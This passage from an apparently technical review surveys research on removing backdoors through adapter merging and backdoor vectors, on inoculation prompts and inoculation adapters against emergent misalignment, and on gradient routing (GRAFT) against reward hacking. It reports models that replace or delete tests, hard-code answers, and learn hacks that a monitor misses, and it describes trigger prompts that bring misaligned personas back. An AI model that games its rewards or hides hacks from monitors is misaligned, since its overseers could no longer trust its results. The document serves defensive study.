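| All five merged with a clean model | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
| Clean model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

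The last row is the practical minimum, because even a clean model misclassifies some of the altered reviews. Merging five backdoored models came close to that minimum and worked better than adding a single clean model. As with the document adapters, averaging preserved the skill all the models shared but diluted each backdoor, which only one model had. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

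The defense also worked when Arora and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate of the rare-word attack fell to 7.0% on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Mistral. The merge rule made almost no difference. In BERT, the average success rate across the five attacks was 23.1% with plain averaging and 22.8% with TIES.

Merging a backdoored model with a single clean model can leave the backdoor almost intact. When the clean model was trained on a different collection of movie reviews, the rare-word attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. With three clean models, trained on movie, restaurant and product reviews, the rate fell to 13.1%. Longer training also made a backdoor harder to remove by merging. After a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data was merged with a clean model trained for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time.

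A later test suggests that dilution can take effect abruptly. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same averaging to a backdoor designed with merging in mind. The attack succeeded 91.67% of the time with two models, 87.5% with three, 16.67% with four, 4.17% with five and never with six or seven. These rates are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used very few prompts, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the drop between three and four models is too large to be noise. It resembles the threshold pattern in other merges, where a modest reduction in an adapter's strength can eliminate most of a behavior.

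Arora and colleagues' results are consistent with *LoRATK*, because their method requires partners trained for the same task. Those partners keep pushing the model toward the correct answer when the trigger appears. An adapter for math or legal summaries wasn't trained on that task, so it may not counteract the backdoor. Averaging seven adapters with different skills would also cut each skill's weight change to a seventh, so the user could lose the skills along with the backdoor.

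### Subtracting a known backdoor

A more targeted defense treats the backdoor as a weight change of its own. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, worked with CLIP image models and defined this change as

backdoor vector = weights of the backdoored model − weights of a clean model for the same task

Adding one backdoor's vector could strengthen another backdoor, especially when their triggers differed only in image position or random seed. The effect was weaker when the attacks had different target labels or came from different tasks. Merging several backdoored models may therefore sometimes dilute each attack less than it did for Arora and colleagues, who used five triggers of different kinds.

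The same overlap makes a defense possible. The defender trains a backdoor with a simple trigger, such as a white square, then subtracts that backdoor's vector from the merged model. Pawlak and colleagues report that this weakens attacks even when the defender doesn't know their trigger, data or target. They attribute this to the strongest attacks exploiting weaknesses in the shared base model, which makes their vectors similar. If so, a backdoor that doesn't use these weaknesses may survive the subtraction.

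Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, object that subtraction also damages ordinary performance, because the same weights can serve both the backdoor and the task. They instead train an extra model to resist disturbances that resemble the backdoor, then merge it in with a share α. The method assumes that the merged model's internal features are close to a weighted average of the two models' features. For α between 0 and 1, the error in this approximation is at most

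α(1 − α)H‖δ‖²/2

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and H is an upper limit on how sharply the features curve along the path between them. The limit is highest at an equal mix and grows with the square of the distance, so the approximation is safest for models that have moved little from their common base. Zhu, Hu and colleagues report strong suppression of backdoors in image models, both with full fine-tuning and with adapters.

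## Training a task adapter beside one that already has the unwanted trait

Merging in a clean model and subtracting a backdoor's weight change both alter weights after training. A developer can also try to keep a new adapter from learning an unwanted trait during training, by training it beside a second adapter that already has the trait. Because the second adapter already produces the bad behavior found in the training data, training pushes the new one less toward it. The developer then discards the second adapter.

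### Learning from the error that remains

When two adapters are active in the same model, both contribute to its output. The training loss depends on that output, so each adapter learns only from the error that remains after the other's contribution.

A single number is enough to show the effect. Suppose the training data calls for a trait of strength 1.0. A frozen adapter supplies s, and a new adapter supplies w, which starts at zero. With squared error, the loss is

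(1.0 − s − w)²

and training moves w toward 1.0 − s. If the frozen adapter supplies 0.8, training pushes the new one toward only 0.2. Removing the frozen adapter then leaves a trait of strength 0.2, compared with 1.0 if the new adapter had trained alone.

The same arithmetic can make the new adapter learn more of the unwanted trait. If the frozen part supplies −0.3, the new adapter learns 1.3 to reach a total of 1. This would explain a result in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, where pushing a model's activations away from the misaligned direction during training roughly doubled its misalignment rate.

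Training a language model raises the probability p of each token in the example answer. With the standard loss, the push on that token's score is 1 − p, so it is 0.9 when p is 0.1 but only 0.1 if a frozen adapter has already raised p to 0.9. The push never quite reaches zero because the model has no fixed target strength to reach, so long training can still teach the new adapter some of the trait.

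If neither adapter is frozen and both start at zero and learn at the same speed, each ends at 0.5, so half of a trait the developer intended for one adapter ends up in the other.

### Tasks that pull a shared adapter in opposite directions

Tasks that share a single adapter can have the opposite problem, in which each task has plenty of error to learn from but the updates conflict. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, argue that low rank makes this worse because the tasks have fewer directions to share. Their remedy, Ortho-LoRA, computes a gradient for each task, which gives the direction in which the weights should change. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ point partly against each other (g₁·g₂ < 0), it replaces the first with

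g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

For example, let g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and ‖g₂‖² is 2, so g₁ becomes (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). This is perpendicular to g₂, so a small step along it still helps the first task and no longer harms the second. Ortho-LoRA does this separately for A and B, so two tasks can use the same features of the input even if they need different outputs.

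Yang and colleagues tested Ortho-LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with three tasks: logical inference, paraphrase detection and sentiment. Separate adapters averaged 89.9, an ordinary shared adapter 88.4 and Ortho-LoRA 89.6. Yang and colleagues claim in the abstract that Ortho-LoRA recovered 95% of the lost performance, but by these averages it recovered 80%. Its gain over ordinary joint training shrank from 1.3 points at rank 4 to 0.7 at rank 32, as one would expect if low rank causes some of the conflict.

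This is a remedy for lost skills and would probably do little about leaks. If training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice both push an adapter toward recklessness, their gradients agree along that direction, so the method has nothing to remove.

### Inoculation by prompt

Inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted trait during training and drops the request afterward, relies on the remaining error without a second adapter. The AI Security Institute describes a toy case in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompt says the model always speaks Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English. The prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training mainly has to teach the capitals. *Inoculation Prompting* found that an instruction works only if its meaning fits the trait, as this explanation predicts.

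*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which the method cut the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning.

But a prompt can only bring out behavior the model will already produce when asked. A safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech, a model that has only been pretrained may not follow the instruction, and a prompt can't give a model a skill it lacks. In each case s stays near zero and the new adapter learns nearly the whole trait.

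### Inoculation by adapter

Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, in three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a new task adapter on data that shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task adapter alone.

In one setup, the wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was the broad misalignment that follows training on reckless advice about extreme sports. GPT-4.1 translated the answers in the sports dataset into French, so every task example taught both traits. Riché and colleagues built the inoculation adapter's training data by taking about 5,000 prompts from a general chat dataset and having Qwen3-32B rewrite the answers to be flagrantly misaligned. They trained this adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,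 froze it, and trained the task adapter beside it on 5,000 French sports examples.

After removing the inoculation adapter, the researchers tested the model on ordinary user messages and on general questions like those used to measure emergent misalignment. The model was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt and spoke French about as often. The inoculation adapter had not been trained on French or the sports data. In most of the other setups, too, an adapter trained on unrelated prompts worked about as well as one trained on the task's own prompts, so a developer could reuse one adapter for many tasks.

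Two controls support the explanation based on remaining error. A frozen adapter of the same size with random weights did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. A frozen adapter trained on an irrelevant trait gave some protection, but significantly less than one trained on the unwanted trait. This partial protection suggests a second effect: the task adapter comes to depend on any trained adapter beside it, so some of what it learned stops working when that adapter is removed.

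### An ability that no prompt can call up

The cipher setup tests a skill that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't have, since the model could not write in the cipher when told to. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". Riché and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 answers in enciphered French, with French as the wanted trait and the cipher as the unwanted one. They had already trained the inoculation adapter on about 48,000 enciphered answers to other prompts.

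Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned much less of the cipher and answered in plain French, although the task data contained no plain French. The frozen adapter presumably handled the enciphering during training, so the model mainly had to learn which language to use.

The cipher was hard to learn even without protection. After ordinary fine-tuning, the quality of the deciphered French was close to 0 with 5,000 examples, around 5 with 15,000 and just above 20 with 50,000. The experiment therefore shows that the method can hold back a skill the model is only starting to learn, but it is weaker evidence that the method can hold back a skill the model learns easily from the same data.

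### Gates that turn the frozen adapter down

In the one-number example, the frozen inoculation adapter affects only the unwanted trait. In a real model, it changes the activations that the task adapter receives, so the task adapter may learn to write French only when the activations look misaligned. Removing the inoculation adapter then makes the model write less French. In a discussion of the forum post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers gives this as the reason that wanted traits weaken. In the one setup where the researchers let the inoculation adapter keep learning slowly, the model lost much of the wanted trait, and the unwanted trait was suppressed only slightly more.

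Their remedy is to let training turn the frozen adapter down where the data doesn't call for it. A gated inoculation adapter contributes

Bᵤ(g(x) ⊙ Aᵤx), where g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Bᵤ and Aᵤ are the frozen factors, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate g(x) holds r numbers, one for each rank of the adapter, which all start at 0.5 and can change from token to token. Within the gated adapter, only W and b are trained. They learn 30 times faster than the task adapter, so the gate can adjust before the task adapter has learned much.

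The complementary-gated version also turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the inoculation adapter up:

Bᵤ(g(x) ⊙ Aᵤx) + B((1 − g(x)) ⊙ Ax)

If g is 0.9 at some token, the task adapter acts at a tenth of its strength there, and the updates it receives from that token are also a tenth as large. The task adapter therefore learns less from tokens that show the unwanted trait. The developer removes the gates along with the inoculation adapter, so the task adapter then acts at full strength everywhere. That may help it keep the wanted trait, but it may also be why this version's answers were less coherent than those of a safely trained model in three of nine setups.

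### Nine setups and four alternatives

Riché and colleagues compared their adapters with inoculation prompting and three other methods, all of which act only during training:

- Preventative steering adds a fixed vector that pushes the model's activations toward the unwanted trait. The vector is the difference between average activations under prompts that ask for the trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. Like a frozen adapter, it supplies some of the trait in advance.
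- Concept ablation erases the directions associated with the trait from the activations, h ← h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are those directions. A task adapter can compensate for a constant push away from a trait, but here anything it writes along the erased directions disappears at once, so it gets no benefit from writing there.
- KL regularization penalizes changes to the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts.

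The nine setups use five model families. Besides French and the cipher, the wanted traits include citing academic sources and using technical terms, and the unwanted ones include dangerous medical advice, hate speech and sycophancy. To average results across traits, Riché and colleagues put each trait on a scale where 0 is the original model's level. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after fine-tuning on data that shows only that trait. For example, if the original model misbehaved 2% of the time, the fine-tuned one 42% and a protected one 12% (made-up rates), the protected model would score (12 − 2)/(42 − 2) = 0.25 on the unwanted trait.

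On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits better than all four alternatives, but it kept less of the wanted traits. The two gated versions kept at least as much of the wanted traits as the alternatives did. In an earlier version of the comparison, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did in ten of twelve setups and about as much in the other two. It kept less of the wanted trait when the task was to cite academic sources, use technical terms or insert advertising. It kept more when the task was to respond in French, perhaps because the choice of language has little to do with whether advice is harmful.

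The results varied so much between setups that the 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the team says it can't confidently conclude how much better its methods are than preventative steering and inoculation prompting. Three of the nine setups were designed to be hard for inoculation prompting, which favored the adapters. However, the alternatives benefited from how runs were selected. In the four misalignment setups, the results for inoculation prompting and preventative steering were each the best of three prompts, and in every setup the result for KL regularization was the best of three strengths. The inoculation adapter was the first one trained, with no selection.

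KL regularization did poorly while persona-preserving regularization succeeded with a similar penalty because the two experiments had different goals. Zhao and colleagues wanted a behavior to stay under one prompt, so they needed a penalty that blocks all spread. Riché and colleagues wanted French to spread but not misalignment, and a penalty that resists any change on neutral prompts holds back both.

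### Triggers left by inoculation prompts

After an inoculation prompt is removed at the end of training, some other prompts can still bring the trait back. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

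The study also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona that training on harmless biographical facts can produce. The inoculation prompt used in training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The rates below are for questions that included the formatting instruction that triggers the persona, since the study found no unusual behavior without it. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten inoculated models tested without a system prompt, four never gave that name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!" the rate was zero in some models and as high as 90% in others. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only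 very similar wording brought the persona back, so the size of the problem depends on the inoculation prompt.

Training a model on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt reduces the problem in some models. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers this way, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt no longer had any effect. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the prompt had already supplied nearly everything in the self-written answers.

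A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it will act as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice, using the malicious-assistant prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious-assistant prompt. For many other prompts, they recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and compared them with the average activations for the inoculated training examples.

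| Behavior and model size | Rank correlation with activation similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Kwon and colleagues chose the layer for each case by comparing all the layers on held-out prompts. Activation similarity was the better predictor in every case, especially for capitals. A tester could therefore screen thousands of prompts by their activations and generate answers only for the most suspicious ones. The correlations don't show that similar activations cause the behavior to return.

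### Narrowing the trigger with clean examples

As with backdoors, examples of good behavior without the inoculation prompt can help confine a trait to that prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took a clean 5% of the data, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and repeated it until it made up 25% of the training data. They gave these examples varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest.

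Compared with ordinary inoculation prompting, this method reduced leakage under unrelated prompts in all six setups and kept more of the wanted trait on average. It also lowered emergent misalignment in all three setups with harmful advice. A control repeated the same clean examples equally often but gave them the inoculation prompt too. The control leaked more, so the varied prompts account for part of the benefit.

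The method depends on keeping answers with the unwanted trait out of the clean examples. Mixing some in raised leakage substantially, while inoculating some clean answers by mistake had little effect. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. The model also still shows the unwanted trait when prompted for it.

### Triggers left by inoculation adapters

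An inoculation adapter should leave fewer triggers, because the cue during training was a weight change, which a user's prompt can't restore. Riché and colleagues tested this by giving their models system prompts that should not trigger the unwanted trait. Some negated the inoculation prompt, as in "You do not write every response in ALL CAPS". Others copied its structure ("You write every response in bold"), reused its keywords or described a job related to the task data.

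Some prompts raise a trait in any model, so the original model's response has to be subtracted. Riché and colleagues define the strength of a trigger prompt P as

[rate under P − rate under a neutral prompt] in the trained model − [the same difference] in the original model

Suppose P raises the rate of a trait from 5% to 30% in the trained model and from 5% to 10% in the original. P's strength is then 25 − 5 = 20 points.

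Inoculation prompting left clear accidental triggers in four of the five setups Riché and colleagues tested. In the capitals setup, negated prompts and prompts with shared keywords brought the capitals back strongly. They report that any clear trigger for the plain inoculation adapter also worked on the original model or a safely trained one. In the fifth setup, both methods may have slightly strengthened an existing tendency toward poetic answers. Four in five overstates how common the problem is, because the researchers chose three of the setups knowing that inoculation prompting left triggers there.

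The gated versions lose some of this advantage. The gated adapter left a few weak triggers. The complementary-gated one, which kept wanted traits best, left substantially more, though they were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. Cues in the task data can also remain as triggers. In the earlier comparison, a model trained on sports advice with advertising showed a weak trigger when a prompt placed it in a related job, such as working at an adventure sports shop. The inoculation adapter had learned misalignment in general, so it did nothing to break the link between misalignment and sports.

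Riché and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one model converses with another to draw out harmful behavior. For two setups, they ran 20 conversations of up to ten turns with each model, pooled the 50 worst prompts from each protected model, and tried them all on every model. On these prompts, the models trained with inoculation adapters were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The search was small, so it is only weak evidence that no triggers remain.

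Another weakness is that models trained beside an inoculation adapter often show the unwanted trait more strongly when directly asked for it than models trained on safe data do. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning weakens refusals whichever method they use.

The method is also untested in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it generates itself. An active inoculation adapter would probably make the model try the unwanted behavior more often, as an inoculation prompt can, giving that behavior more chances to be rewarded. With fixed training data, a developer who can identify suspect examples could switch the adapter on only for those, much as other methods mask gradients when a monitor flags an example.

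## Sending unwanted behavior into an adapter that is later removed

To use an inoculation adapter, developers first have to collect examples of the unwanted trait and train the adapter on them. Gradient routing needs only one training run, in which one part of the model learns the unwanted behavior while the rest learns the task. Developers then delete the part that learned the unwanted behavior. They still have to recognize some of the bad examples, but not all of them.

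### Choosing which weights learn from an example

In ordinary training, the gradient from each example can change every trainable weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by numbers that depend on the example, usually 1 to let an update through or 0 to block it. The model still computes its answer in the normal way.

One method removes a skill by adding neurons to some layers, routing the updates from unwanted examples mainly to those neurons, and deleting the neurons after training. Researchers tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained from scratch on children's stories. The unwanted examples were stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. When the researchers flagged every such story, leaving those stories out of the training data gave the most lasting removal. When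 they flagged only some, routing removed more of the skill than leaving out the flagged stories did. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

Routing affects more than the examples a developer flags. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed the updates for predicting the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. Afterward, the words most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had routed none of these words. This effect helps when a developer has missed some of the bad examples, but it could also route related knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

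### Missing and wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few weights in each layer for the unwanted knowledge and treat the training data in three ways:

- On flagged examples, the whole model runs but only the reserved weights learn.
- On examples known to be clean, the reserved weights are off and only the other weights learn.
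- On everything else, the whole model runs and all the weights learn.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. To measure how much unwanted knowledge had reached the other weights, they trained models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted skill, and left some of the Spanish unflagged. They define leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same skill / unflagged Spanish tokens in training

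In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unflagged. With the reserved weights off, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of these two token counts, here 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.007. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unflagged. By this definition, filtering out only the flagged stories always gives a leakage of 1.

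Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because many of its words are different. Shilov and colleagues also chose the unflagged stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of cases.

The researchers also tested inaccurate flags by varying how much Spanish the classifier missed and how much English it flagged by mistake. Masking generally removed Spanish better than filtering did, unless the classifier caught all the Spanish. In most cases masking also left the model worse at English, and this loss was largest when the flags were most accurate. Masking is therefore most useful when good labels are hard to get.

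A separate test suggests that the knowledge was missing, not just suppressed. Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the model to relearn it. The model took 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a model trained without biology or related subjects. A model treated with a standard method for removing knowledge after training needed only 50.

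In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the labels were missing, a model with a subject's module removed predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The figure was 85% both for filtering and for LoRA adapters trained separately on a frozen base. Some of the 60% probably reflects general language ability. With complete labels, the modules and the LoRA adapters both gave results close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

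### GRAFT

Reinforcement learning makes missing labels a bigger problem, because the model can learn to produce the cases a monitor misses. In a small grid game, Cloud and colleagues found that an agent penalized for reaching the wrong goal learned to avoid it only where the penalty could apply.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing on language models that learn to reward hack. Their method, GRAFT, attaches two adapters of equal size to a frozen base model. Each adapter is a group of extra neurons in every layer, not a LoRA matrix. One adapter stays in the final model and the other doesn't. Training repeats four steps:

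1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of answers to each task, and the environment rewards them.
2. A monitor flags the answers in which it detects reward hacking.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the removable adapter, at double strength.
4. With only the kept adapter on, the model also practices in a separate "anchor" environment that offers no way to hack. These answers update only the kept adapter.

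After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter. The monitor never changes the reward for an answer in the main environment, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its hacks.

The anchor environment trains the kept adapter without the removable one. Otherwise, the kept adapter could come to depend on the removable adapter and stop working properly without it.

GRAFT also changes how the model compares answers. The training algorithm normally scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose two flagged answers earn 1, and two unflagged answers earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the unflagged answers score +0.25 and −0.75. Together they would mostly teach the kept adapter what to avoid. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the average, which makes it 0.5 and gives scores of +0.5 and −0.5. (The algorithm then divides by the spread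 of the rewards.)

### Why ordinary Adam interferes

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. This cancels any change in the overall scale of the gradient, including the changes GRAFT is designed to make.

Suppose half the answers are flagged, and the flagged half and the unflagged half each contribute 0.5 to the gradient of some weight. Without routing, the gradient is 1 in both adapters. With routing, it is 0.5 in the kept adapter, which ignores flagged answers, and 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 in the removable one, which counts them twice.

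| | Kept adapter | Removable adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient without routing | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient with routing | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Step with ordinary Adam | 1 | 1 |
| Step with GRAFT's version | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary Adam would make the two steps equal again. Flagged answers still wouldn't update the kept adapter, but it would learn twice as fast as intended from unflagged answers, including any hacks the monitor missed. Across both adapters, unflagged answers would account for 1.33 of the total step and flagged ones for 0.67. The combined model would then favor hacks that escape the monitor, much as if the monitor had lowered the reward for the hacks it caught.

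GRAFT's version of Adam estimates the gradient's size as if there were no routing. In the example, it divides both gradients by 1, which preserves the intended steps.

### Reward hacking in arithmetic puzzles

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and a test program, and earns the full reward if its solution passes its own test. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that it used each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced test and none of the other hacks. Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that made hacking more likely, after which it hacked on 4.7% of attempts. They then ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each alternative with three.

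With both adapters attached, the GRAFT model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the removable adapter cut hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. On a version of the puzzles where the model couldn't hack, its solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common.

Penalizing flagged answers stopped the model from replacing the test, but the model instead deleted the number check on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would think this model never hacked. With no intervention, the model replaced the test on most attempts, and training collapsed in two of three runs. A model trained only in the anchor environment did not learn to hack, but it barely improved at the puzzles.

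Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and models trained with either method solved fewer puzzles than models trained with GRAFT. But when Ward and colleagues made hacking impossible on half the puzzles, inoculation prompting did about as well as GRAFT on both hacking and puzzles solved.

### What the kept adapter learns without routing

Ward and colleagues also trained the two adapters without the monitor, so every answer to a puzzle updated both. They still deleted one at the end. The remaining adapter solved as many puzzles as the one from GRAFT, but hacked on about 22% of attempts.

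This comparison is the clearest measure of leakage between jointly trained adapters. Both methods delete an adapter of the same size, so losing half the added weights can't explain why GRAFT's kept adapter hacks so rarely. The gap of about 20 points comes from routing. Without routing, both adapters learn to hack, even if one is labeled "removable", because both start with no effect on the model and learn from the same errors. Two equal adapters split a trait in the same way in the one-number example.

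The hacking also carried over to other programming tasks. Ward and colleagues tested the models on hackable versions of two standard problem sets, LeetCode and HumanEval. The table shows how often each model hacked.

| Model | Number puzzles | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | up to 38% | 39.6% | 8.7% |
| GRAFT, kept adapter only | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
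| No routing, kept adapter only | about 22% | about 25% | about 3% |

On LeetCode, the models mostly hacked by writing the expected answers into their code, which they could not have practiced on the puzzles. The adapters had therefore learned a broader tendency than replacing a test. With routing, deleting one adapter also removed this broader tendency, whereas much of it remained without routing.

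The 22% doesn't measure how the hacking was divided between the two sets of weights, because half of a learned change to the weights can produce far more or less than half of the behavior. Routing also changes which answers the model writes during training, so the model didn't train on identical data in the two runs.

An experiment with fixed training data avoids this last problem. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI agents doing programming tasks, half of which showed reward hacking. They flagged a random fifth of the hacking records. They used a random 1% of the unflagged data, some of which contained hacking, for the anchor updates. They then tested each model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to cheat.

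When instructed to hack, the GRAFT model never did. When two adapters were trained without routing and only one was kept, the model hacked on about 80% of tasks, averaged over both choices of adapter. The original model and a model trained only on honest records each hacked on about 30%. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer may not want a model to ignore an instruction to hack, so they treat this result only as evidence that GRAFT can suppress a tendency.

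Without the prompt, the benefit of routing largely disappeared. Most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences are weak evidence. But the results suggest that an adapter can learn a behavior from joint training that rarely appears under ordinary prompts.

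### Hacks the monitor cannot see

Ward and colleagues built six toy environments for SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, to test whether GRAFT also removes undetected hacks. In one of them, the model answers questions such as what color a banana is. It earns 1 point for the right answer, plus 0.1 for each different word it includes from "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", with the bonus capped at 0.3. The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". A model penalized for flagged answers learned to say "indeed" all the time.

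In all six environments, GRAFT's kept adapter hacked less than models trained with any alternative, often even when the monitor flagged only a random 10% of the hacks it could detect. In many cases, this reduction came with weaker performance on the intended task. The kept adapter also received some direct training against hacking, because the anchor updates in these experiments used the same environment with a penalty for flagged answers.

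GRAFT clearly failed in one environment after a change to the monitor. In an addition task with the same four bonus words, the original monitor detected only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues switched to a monitor that missed "indeed" and detected the other three, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. They think GRAFT worked in other reversed environments because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. In the addition task, the reversed monitor would have missed about 80% of the untrained model's hacks. But the same is true of the banana task, where GRAFT worked, so the initial share of undetected hacks is a poor guide to whether the method will work.

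### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the removal of unflagged behavior to absorption. Training on flagged examples builds features in the removable part that help produce the unwanted behavior. These features also help produce the behavior in unflagged examples, so training on those examples strengthens them and is less likely to build new ones elsewhere.

An example shows why existing features could attract further learning. Suppose each adapter contributes b·a to the output, where a is how strongly it detects a chance to hack and b is how strongly it acts on that signal. For an error e, plain gradient descent changes b in proportion to e·a, and so changes the contribution in proportion to e·a². If a is 1 in the removable adapter and 0.1 in the kept one, the removable adapter accounts for 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, of the change. Adam evens out the step sizes, which lowers this to about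 91%. If an undetected hack relies on a different cue, and a is 0.1 for that cue in both adapters, they split the change equally and the kept adapter learns to hack.

Absorption should therefore fail when flagged and unflagged cases have little in common, or when the kept adapter learns the behavior before enough flagged examples arrive. Absorption also requires the removable part to be active on unflagged examples. Cloud and colleagues tested an older design, DEMix, in which each example runs through only one of two modules. Unflagged unwanted stories ran only through the module that was kept, which learned them, so deleting the module for unwanted stories did not help.

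The direct evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly Spanish text would update each group of weights, relative to the weights' size, in a model trained with complete labels. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, even without masking. But it updated the other weights nearly as much as English text did, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. The direction of those updates may matter more than their size. In the toy environments, Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind.

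They offer two other reasons why undetected hacks might stay out of the kept adapter. First, a model that already earns full reward by replacing the test would gain little from finding another hack. This probably explains much of the number-puzzle result, where undetected hacks never became common, so there was little to absorb. It can't explain the results with fixed training data, where undetected hacks were present from the start. Second, the removable adapter may act like an inoculation adapter, making hacks so likely that little error remains for the kept adapter to learn from. Inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation, because GRAFT did better than a frozen inoculation adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment.

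LoRA adapters seem less suited to absorption than extra neurons. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA separated the behaviors less well, and they suggest this is because two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix. If each adapter's rank were high enough to represent any change to that matrix, training on any unflagged example would push both toward the same change, whatever either had learned before. Adapters of lower rank may have a weaker version of this problem.

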